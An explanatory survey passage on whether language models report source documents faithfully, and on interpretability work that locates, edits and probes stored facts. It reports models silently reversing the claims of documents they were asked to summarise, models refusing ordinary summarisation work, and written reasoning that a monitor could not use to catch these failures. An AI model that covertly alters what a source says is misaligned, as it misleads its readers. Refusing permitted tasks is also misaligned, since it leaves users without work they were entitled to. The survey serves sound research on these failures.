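Two models with similar gaps can affect readers very differently. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents with unacceptable claims and silently reversed the claims in only 1.3%. Across all topics, refusals made up about 19 of the 33 percentage points by which it fell short of full faithfulness on these documents. Counting refusals as acceptable would shrink its gap from 32.3 to about 13 points. A refusal is unhelpful, but the reader knows that they don't have a summary.

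Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 31.2 points after preference training, but it silently reversed 46.9% of the claims on safety topics. A reader of one of those summaries would believe that the document supported the opposite of its conclusion.

The label "safety topics" can also mislead, because 282 of the 386 pairs in this group concern stereotypes about groups of people and only 52 concern health. Claude faithfully reported 87.5% of the false health and science claims but only 25.2% of the stereotypes, compared with 64.4% and 58.9% for GPT-4o.

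The claims in the stereotype pairs also differ in how offensive they are. One pair contrasts the claim that people of all religions vary widely with the claim that Muslims are "criminal and dangerous". A model might refuse to repeat the second claim because it is offensive, regardless of what the model has learned about its truth. The mathematics pairs isolate disagreement better because a wrong integral is not offensive. The gap is smaller for these pairs but still substantial.

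### How the gap grows during training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish a checkpoint from each stage of training after pretraining, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The next is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one, without a separate model to score them. The last is reinforcement learning that rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the solution to a mathematical problem.

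| Model | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after DPO | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. The larger Tulu-3 model had the smaller gap before DPO and the larger one afterwards, so size alone didn't produce its gap.

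On safety topics, DPO mainly replaced Tulu-3 70B's faithful reports of unacceptable claims with silent reversals. Faithfulness on these claims fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues describe DPO as training away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible.

They propose that the preference data causes this by marking faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse response. They tested part of this explanation by training their own 8B model with and without safety-related data. Removing that data raised faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, which suggests that safety training contributes. But the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so most of it had some other cause.

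A second test used the reward model released with Tulu-3, which scores responses according to learned human preferences. It preferred the faithful summary in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on contested questions. When the researchers repeated the test with real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model slightly preferred unfaithful responses on safety topics, but the preference was not statistically significant.

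Zahraei and colleagues also rebuilt the DPO data so that the preferred responses were faithful summaries of unacceptable claims, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that preference data can reduce the gap, but not that the original data created it. Separating the effect of DPO from the effect of its data would require training matched models on the same data with different algorithms, which they leave to future work.

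### Asking the model to reason, or to stick to the document

The gap grew for 17 of the 22 checkpoints when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, even though a model could use that reasoning to restate that its task is to report the document. Some of the increases were tiny, but Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Reasoning widened the gap for Tulu-3 checkpoints that had only been fine-tuned, but narrowed it for those that had also been through DPO. In Tulu-3 70B after DPO, the gap fell from 31.2 to 26.1 points, and silent reversals on safety topics fell from 46.9% to 22.3%.

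When Claude reasoned first, its gap hardly changed, but its faithfulness fell sharply. It faithfully reported 10.3% of the unacceptable claims and only 42.4% of the acceptable ones, and it often treated the documents as parodies or thought experiments. A model that becomes suspicious of every source can have the same gap as one that distrusts only false sources.

A monitor could not reliably tell from the written reasoning that a summary would be unfaithful. Claude often produced long arguments that a document was misinformation. This could look responsible to a monitor who did not know that the task was only to summarise. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning covered the document's structure or style but not the change to its claim.

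The researchers then told 15 of the models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Faithfulness on the unacceptable claims rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude. Four other models became less faithful, and one didn't change.

Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on the stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6% because the instruction also banned disclaimers. Without the instruction, the model often reported the claim and added a separate note of disagreement. These notes disappeared when the instruction was added.

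### How far the FaithConflict results reach

The labels depend heavily on wording. The judge's instructions count phrases such as "according to the document" and "the passage states" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful. "The guidebook says 1927" would probably be labeled unfaithful, even though it reports the guidebook accurately. A separate note of disagreement counts as faithful, but an added sentence beginning with "However" counts as unfaithful, although both can give the reader the same information.

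This matters little for Tulu-3 70B's main result, because most of its failures were silent reversals. It matters more when a model reasons first, because hedging then accounts for nearly half of Llama 3.1 70B's failures on unacceptable claims.

Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the basic prompt, they judged 37% to 46% of the summaries unfaithful, depending on the model. Most of the failures were hedges, and only 2 of the test's 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. Some of the hedges may just have attributed a claim to the person who posted it. The posts also had no matching versions with true claims, so the test can't show whether models are less faithful to false claims than to true ones.

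Judge models can make this kind of error too. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer, based on the passage, was "Yes". One response repeated the passage accurately, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. If a judge did this in FaithConflict, the gap would look larger than it is.

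However, Zahraei and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators on whether the output was faithful in all 100 cases they checked. A sample of 100 could still miss an error rate of up to about 3%, which could matter for the smallest gaps but can't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points. The annotators also followed the same labelling rules as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that those rules are right.

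The work is a preprint, and its main documents are synthetic. It uses one output per case, so it can't measure how often a model would vary its answer. The researchers also didn't record exact versions of the commercial models, all of which now have successors. They tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on other tasks with the same documents, but excluded both because their outputs were empty or unusable. The evidence for a gap is strong in the tested models, but the size of the gap in today's best models is unknown.

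### Keeping to a list of claims

A model can also be unfaithful when it has no reason to disagree with its source. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a list of short claims and asks it to write a text, such as a biography, using only those claims. The paper's benchmark, PIC-Bench, has about 1,200 examples across eight tasks. Six tasks require the text to include every claim on the list. The other two let the model select the relevant claims, but it still can't add new ones.

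For the six strict tasks, the main measure is an F1 score, which falls when the text adds or omits claims. He and colleagues also count perfect texts, which add and omit nothing. No model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a perfect text more than 30% of the time. When models could select claims, no model exceeded 70%.

He and colleagues describe the first result as hallucination in over 70% of outputs, but that figure includes texts whose only error was an omission. Perfection is also hard to achieve in long texts, and the lists for one biography task average about 50 claims. If the automatic checker wrongly rejected 1% of claims at random, it would fail about 40% of flawless texts with 50 claims. PIC-Bench shows that exact control is difficult, but most individual claims could still be correct.

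The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more faithful. They removed some claims from a list and had a fine-tuned model write a text from the shorter list. They then used a form of DPO to teach the model to prefer whichever text matched the list in the prompt. The average F1 score on the strict tasks rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. DPO therefore doesn't always make models less faithful, and the choice of preferred responses seems to matter a lot.

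Better faithfulness also improved factuality when the supplied claims had been checked first. In a test on birthplaces, a system that generated and verified claims before answering raised factual precision from 65.9% to 86.0% when it used the newly trained model.

### Which property should prevail?

The best argument for correcting a source is that readers may act on what they read, and many won't check it. If a leaflet on infant sleep recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, a parent who asks for a summary might follow that advice. If the model has learned that this is dangerous, repeating the advice without comment could contribute to a death.

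The best reason for a model to report what the source says is that the reader asked what it contains. Suppose a health official is looking for leaflets with dangerous advice. If the model silently changes "stomach" to "back", the official will conclude that the leaflet is safe and leave it in circulation. The summary gives correct medical advice, but it causes harm because it misrepresents the leaflet.

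Silent correction also hides the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model disagrees with 100 documents and is right in 95 cases. If it silently corrects them all, readers get 95 true claims about the world, 5 false ones, and 100 false impressions of what the documents contain. They can't tell which 5 corrections were wrong unless they open the documents.

When a source makes a false health claim, the model should usually report the claim and openly disagree with it. "The leaflet recommends stomach sleeping, but this increases the risk of sudden infant death" serves both the official and the parent. Zahraei and colleagues similarly object to covert changes when a user asks what a document claims, but accept intervention when a user asks what to do.

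The case for faithfulness is stronger when software extracts a patient's account. Suppose a patient says she takes 50 mg of a drug that doctors usually prescribe at 5 mg. If the software writes "5 mg", the note will look normal, and the doctor may never learn that she is taking ten times the usual dose. She may also have misspoken, or the software may have misheard her, and a silent correction would hide those possibilities too. The record should say "patient reports taking 50 mg", with a separate warning that the dose is unusual.

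Zahraei and colleagues asked models to extract a document's conclusion almost word for word. Most open models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Asking for near-exact wording therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful record, though the study did not test patient records.

When someone asks a medical question and the model finds a bad search result, the model should put factuality ahead of faithfulness to the source. A person who asks how to treat a toothache wants advice that works, and the web page is only a means of finding it. Accurately reporting a page that recommends motor oil would not answer the question safely. The model should give the best-supported advice and mention the bad page only if the user is likely to come across it.

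However, a model can't simply rely on what it learned in training in these cases. A recent drug warning may contradict that training, just as a false page does. The model needs to consider who published the claim, when, and whether other sources agree.

Plausible errors may be the hardest for models to resist. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. It kept its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. These figures don't measure whether the original answers were true, because the questions came from datasets with more than one acceptable answer. Still, they suggest that a model could reject motor oil as a treatment but accept a wrong dose that looked reasonable.

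A model can resolve much of the conflict by disclosing it openly, but where the disclosure appears in the answer matters. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal that models give two answers, one from memory and one from the source. A summary should give the source's answer first, but in medical advice, a dangerous answer placed first could harm a user who stops reading before the correction.

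A disclaimer can also be wrong and make a reader distrust a correct document. Some outputs, such as a form with one box for a dose, have no room for a disclaimer. Developers may discourage disclaimers by accident. A model trained to score well on strict grounding tests could learn to repeat a dangerous claim without a warning, because the warning would lower its score.

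## Finding and changing the facts a model has stored

When a document says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and a model's summary says Paris, "Paris" must have come from the model's weights. Researchers have tried to find which weights hold a particular fact, and to change what a model states by editing them. Most of this work concerns factual associations, each of which links a subject, a relation and an object (*Eiffel Tower*, *located in*, *Paris*). If developers knew where each association was stored, they could correct a false one without retraining the model.

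### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages a model's computation and then repairs one piece at a time to see which repairs bring the right answer back. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally, save the activations at every token and layer, and record the probability of "Paris". This is the clean run.
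2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before they reach the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names, so "Paris" becomes less likely. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one chosen token and layer, replace the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let the model finish and record the probability of "Paris" again.
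4. Do step 3 for every combination of token and layer.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = *P*(Paris, restored run) − *P*(Paris, corrupted run)

Here are some invented probabilities for a model with 48 layers:

| Run | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | |
| Restored at the first "The", layer 15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
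| Restored at "Tower", layer 15 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Restored at "city", layer 15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Restored at "of", layer 45 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The noise lowers the probability by 0.75, and restoring "Tower" at layer 15 recovers 0.45, or 60% of the loss. Restoring the first "The" has no effect because it comes before the noisy tokens, and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The large effect at "of" is expected because the model's answer is computed from the last position.

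Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original internal state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. This was surprising because the state at that position doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, which specifies the fact needed.

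An activation at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so a large effect there doesn't show which part of the network supplied the fact. The researchers therefore separately restored the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and the attention steps. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. A single block adds little, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together in this version of the test, which makes the location less precise.

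In another test, Meng and colleagues restored an early activation but kept the later feed-forward blocks in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that these layers matter mainly because the middle feed-forward blocks process their output.

Tracing even one fact is slow, because a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 restored runs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper on attributing beliefs to AI systems, points out that the method works for only one fact at a time. A researcher has to choose the fact first, so tracing can't produce an inventory of everything a model has learned.

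### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present, but not how it gets from "Tower" to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement by blocking attention. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if preventing the last position from attending to the subject at some layer makes the answer disappear, the information must have been moving at that layer.

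"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The results suggest that the models recall a fact in three steps.

First, the model adds related information to the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers translated that vector into words, using the calculation that turns a model's final vector into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten early feed-forward blocks in a row at that token, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention.

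Second, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the last position. Blocking this transfer lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.

Third, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention step added a vector whose top word was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks.

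The third step involves selecting as well as copying. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention step) must select it from many other attributes. In 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head also linked the subject directly to the answer, so feed-forward blocks don't seem to hold all of a model's facts.

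The word lists are only an approximation, especially in the early layers. Information can also bypass a blocked connection by first moving to another token, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once. Their three steps describe how these models usually recall a simple fact, but in almost a third of the GPT-2 prompts, the researchers did not find attention extracting the answer this way.

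### How ROME rewrites an association

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing a model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the second table of weights, W₂, in one feed-forward block. It treats W₂ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the list of numbers that the first half of the block produces when it processes a subject, and the value is what the block adds to that subject's vector.

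To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME needs two vectors. It gets the key, kₑ, by running the model on "Eiffel Tower" after various short random texts and averaging the results. It then searches for a value, vᵣ, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the block produced it at "Tower". The search also penalises values that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

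After the edit, the block's output for any key k is

W₂k + s(k) × (vᵣ − W₂kₑ)

where

s(k) = (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk / (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ

The researchers used Wikipedia text to estimate C, a table describing the keys that the block typically receives. For the Eiffel Tower's key, s is 1 and the output is exactly vᵣ. If s is 0 for a key, the output doesn't change. If s were 0.1 for the Louvre's key, its output would move a tenth as far in the same direction, and the model might become slightly more likely to put the Louvre in Rome. The formula uses C to keep this interference small.

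"Rank-one" means that every change the edit makes is a multiple of a single vector, here vᵣ − W₂kₑ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the weight change as one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and uses this unusually simple structure to identify the edited layer.

A good edit should do more than make the model repeat one sentence. Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert, and measured three things:

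- Efficacy is how often the model prefers the new answer on the prompt used for the edit ("Rome" over "Paris").
- The paraphrase score is how often it prefers the new answer when the prompt uses different words.
- The neighbourhood score is how often it still prefers the old answer for related subjects. The Louvre should stay in Paris.

These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
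| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model apply the new answer too widely, while constrained fine-tuning often failed on new wordings. ROME did well on both tests. But the tests are lenient because they only check which of the two answers is more probable. An edit would pass if "Rome" had a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%.

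The edits also have side effects that these scores don't measure. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim is consistent with the new fact, but it is false and doesn't follow from the edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which would need a second edit.

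Some edits ruin the model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced one such failure, which earlier researchers had found, using the tool for exploring edits that they describe in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the denominator in s(k) becomes far too small. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

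ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads an update over several layers and can insert many facts at once. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) used it to insert 500 facts in one batch.

### Does the traced layer predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle feed-forward blocks, then used ROME to change those facts by editing one of the blocks. ROME's success supports causal tracing only if edits elsewhere in the model would have worked less well.

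In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J already got right, then tried to overwrite each one with ROME at nine layers. If tracing had found where the model stored each fact, edits at a given layer should have worked better for facts with a larger traced effect there.

At layer 6, the default layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between edit success and the traced effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the traced effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

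Part of the reason may be that ROME worked at almost every layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with editing methods whose results varied more. They also tested other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

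Tracing did best when the editing task resembled tracing, with the model trained to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even then, it explained only about 3% more, and always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better.

Hase and colleagues concluded that finding where a model's activations carry a fact during a run (tracing) is a different problem from finding where a change in the weights can override it (editing). They summarise one possible explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

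Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store any given fact equally well. If that's true, it's not surprising that the traced layer is a poor guide to where to edit. A successful edit at one of those layers would also be weak evidence that the fact was stored there before. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which edits at random locations worked very well.

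Benz and colleagues found a different problem, which is that the traced layer changes with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, they got these results for the Eiffel Tower:

| Prompt | Layer with the largest effect |
| --- | --- |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

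All three prompts lead to "Paris". For the Space Needle, the traced layer was 18 with one wording and 14 with another. If a fact were stored in a single place, rewording the question shouldn't change the traced layer. However, Benz and colleagues tried only a few facts, and they present the result as something to investigate further.

They also compared an edited fact with an ordinary one. When the unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", the first word connected with South Africa entered its ten most likely words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. If ROME had simply replaced one memory with another, the new answer should have appeared at roughly the same depth as the old one, so in this example the edit seems to have overridden the model's usual process of recall.

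### The case for broad regions

Defenders of causal tracing can reply that it reliably finds a broad region, even if it can't find a single layer. Layers 12, 16 and 20 are all in the middle part of a 48-layer model, and Benz and colleagues say their results tended to converge on a similar region. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

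*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies more directly to Hase and colleagues, arguing that localisation does help if researchers look for the right parts of the model. According to the paper, methods that search for the parts with the largest effect on the output tend to find the ones that extract an answer and put it into the required format. A model edited there may still give the old answer in another format. Edits to the parts that first look up the fact were more robust.

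The broad-region reply is reasonable, but it loses much of the original claim's appeal. The three Eiffel Tower prompts span layers 12 to 20, nearly a fifth of the network, and each of those layers takes part in recalling many other facts. Researchers who know the region know what kind of process to study, but they still can't identify particular weights that contain the location of the Eiffel Tower.

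The region also depends on the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules and found that, in LLaMA-3-8B, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects around layers 7 to 9, while instances of the rule peaked around layers 15 and 16. A developer who corrected a formula only in the earlier layers might therefore leave the instances unchanged.

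### Do other models recall facts in the same way?

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small, so the three-step account might not apply to newer models. Results so far suggest that newer models work in broadly the same way, with some important exceptions.

*Moir* (2026) traced the feed-forward blocks of three newer models before and after training to follow instructions. The strongest effects were in layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, 8 to 14 of OLMo2-7B and 8 to 17 of Qwen3-8B. Instruction training preserved the general pattern but moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. The layers with the strongest effects in a base model may therefore differ from those in the chatbot built from it.

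Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared attention with feed-forward blocks across 17 models, using 100 facts. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early feed-forward blocks brought back the most probability, as in the original work. In Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model, the early attention steps had the larger effect.

The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained further on another DeepSeek model's outputs, so the two are not independent examples. The evidence for Qwen was also inconsistent at first, because restoring early attention had a large effect but holding it in its corrupted state made little difference. Choe and colleagues suggest that the second test fails to suppress attention properly. When they switched the attention steps off completely, the results again supported a role for early attention.

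Park and Jo traced a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that its main early site was in the feed-forward blocks, with a smaller contribution from early attention. They agree with Choe and colleagues that attention matters more in Qwen than in the other families, but disagree about which part matters most. Model size might explain the difference, since the Qwen model that Choe and colleagues feature has 1.5 billion weights.

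Park and Jo focused on masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order instead of from left to right. These models can use text on both sides of a word, so they might not recall facts in the same way as left-to-right models. In the two they tested, the early site was again in the early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token, but its effect was weaker and more spread out. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

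Despite the shared location, edits succeeded in both kinds of model only when the new answer was a single token. With longer answers, such as "Inter Miami", they were much less reliable in the diffusion models. MEMIT had prepared the edit for a completely blank answer, but these models pass through stages in which they have filled in only one of the words. Including those stages when preparing the edit restored much of the performance.

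*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. ROME can be applied here because it requires only a matrix of weights that maps one vector to another, and most neural networks have many of these.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. If restoring a whole set of experts brings the answer back, the fact might depend on one expert or on several working together.

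In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested this in two models. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to check the choice. They measured the model's preference for the true answer over a false one, rather than the answer's probability.

In Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, restoring one chosen expert in layer 44 brought back 51.4% as much of the preference as restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, restoring the chosen expert worked less well than restoring others that were active at the same time. Restoring the two experts the router had picked worked better than restoring other pairs. So much of the effect can come from a single expert in one model but depend on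 a pair of experts in another.

This study restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so its results concern how a model produces its answer and provide little evidence about the early site at "Tower". Restoring the Qwen3 expert usually made the true answer more likely but never made it the model's top prediction.

### Attribution graphs before and after an edit

An attribution graph shows in more detail how a model reaches an answer. To make one, researchers train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using a large dictionary of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as French museums. The graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how much each contributed to the answer.

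Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made graphs for the small model Gemma-2-2B before and after using MEMIT to change its stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The features that disappeared included one that responded to "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another connected with the French Revolution. New features responded to "in Rome, Italy", to Caesar and the Roman legions, and to rival popes. The edit apparently changed related ideas as well as the name of the city.

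The locations of these features are weaker evidence. Many of the new features were at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers MEMIT had edited, so their position mostly reflects the choice of where to edit. The features that disappeared were mainly at the last position in layers 15 to 25, where the model was preparing its answer, and at the words "in the". Some features also changed in a dozen unrelated edits, so they probably reflect MEMIT itself and have little to do with Paris or Rome.

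Friedman and Song then tested groups of features by changing them in the unedited model, using 24 edits. Turning on the features that their method selected raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. The two choices worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer. The dictionary also matched the model less closely after an edit, because it had been trained on the unedited version. The graphs are useful for seeing what an edit does, but they can't show that "Paris" had been in the edited layers to begin with.

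### When the prompt and the stored fact compete

The tracing experiments above used short prompts with no source document, so the model had to get the answer from its weights. When a user pastes in a page that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, feed-forward blocks can still add "Paris" to the vector at "Tower", but attention can also copy "Rome" from the page.

Both routes end at the last position, where the model gives each possible next word a score. If we consider only these two answers,

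*P*(Rome) = 1 / (1 + e^(Paris score − Rome score))

Suppose the stored association gives "Paris" a score of 4, and the page gives "Rome" a score of 5. The model will answer "Rome" about 73% of the time. If the user adds an instruction to rely only on the page, and this raises the score for "Rome" to 7, the model will answer "Rome" about 95% of the time. The stored association contributes 4 in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that score would miss that the model contradicts the page much less often with the instruction.

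Real models are more complicated, because later layers can strengthen or weaken what earlier ones added. But experiments on their answers show the same thing. GPT-4o became much more faithful when Zahraei and colleagues told it to report only what a document stated. The instruction did not change its weights, so any map of the facts stored in them would have stayed the same. Tests by Sun and colleagues showed that the source's plausibility also matters.

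Training can also change whether a model answers from its stored facts or from the passage it is given. The model that Longpre and colleagues trained on altered passages may have learned to rely more on the passage without losing the original facts, but they didn't examine the model's internals to check.

A researcher could measure this competition directly with the blocking method used by Geva and colleagues. The researcher would give the model the page about Rome, block attention from the last position to the word "Rome" on the page, and see whether "Paris" returns. If the probability of "Paris" rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the page had been suppressing the stored answer. If it stayed at 0.2, the information might have reached the last position through other tokens, or the model might not have had a strong stored answer. The test would have to cover many documents and wordings, because the balance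 can change with each.

The two routes also interact. Benz and colleagues gave the model a Space Needle prompt containing the word "downtown", and "Seattle" was among its ten most likely words by layer 2 or 3, far earlier than the traced layer. When they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" didn't appear that early. Words in a document can therefore trigger stored associations unrelated to what the document claims.

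Many documents contain information that a model has not stored. For example, a model has learned nothing about the dose that a particular patient reported this morning. A map of the model's associations would not include that dose, but the model can still misreport it.

Correcting a stored fact could make a model less faithful. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1927. When it summarises a guidebook that gives the same date, its stored fact doesn't conflict with the text. If a developer uses ROME to change the stored date to 1937, the model will answer more questions about the bridge correctly, but it may also start changing the guidebook's date in its summaries without telling the reader.

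## Reading truth from a model's activations

Tracing and editing deal with one fact at a time, so neither helps much with checking a sentence that a model has just written. Researchers attempt this more general task with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to estimate some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. With a reliable probe, a system could warn users about a false statement without looking anything up.

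### How researchers build and score a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a standard recipe:

1. Collect labelled statements. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the vector at its last token in one layer. By then, attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence.
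3. Use 70% of the statements to train a linear classifier that separates the true ones from the false ones.
4. Test the classifier on the other 30%, and then on different kinds of statement.

For a statement with vector *h*, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average vector in the training set and *w* is a list of weights that training adjusts. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, with *h* − *μ* = (2, −1) and *w* = (0.8, 0.3), then *z* would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.3, and *p* would be about 0.79. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving a vector in the direction of *w* raises *p*.

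The last step of the recipe matters most. In Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, but this training set has only 1,116 statements, so a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Good results on new sentences about cities are better evidence than a good fit to the training statements, but the probe may still have learned something specific to cities.

Most studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. This is as informative as a perfect score, because reversing the ranking would give 1.0.

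### Four things a probe might detect

People call many classifiers truth probes or lie detectors, but these classifiers can measure quite different things. For example, the two models from the discussion of honesty both answer "1927", Model A because it learned that date and Model B because the user insists on it, although Model B had learned 1937. Suppose both have also just read the true sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937".

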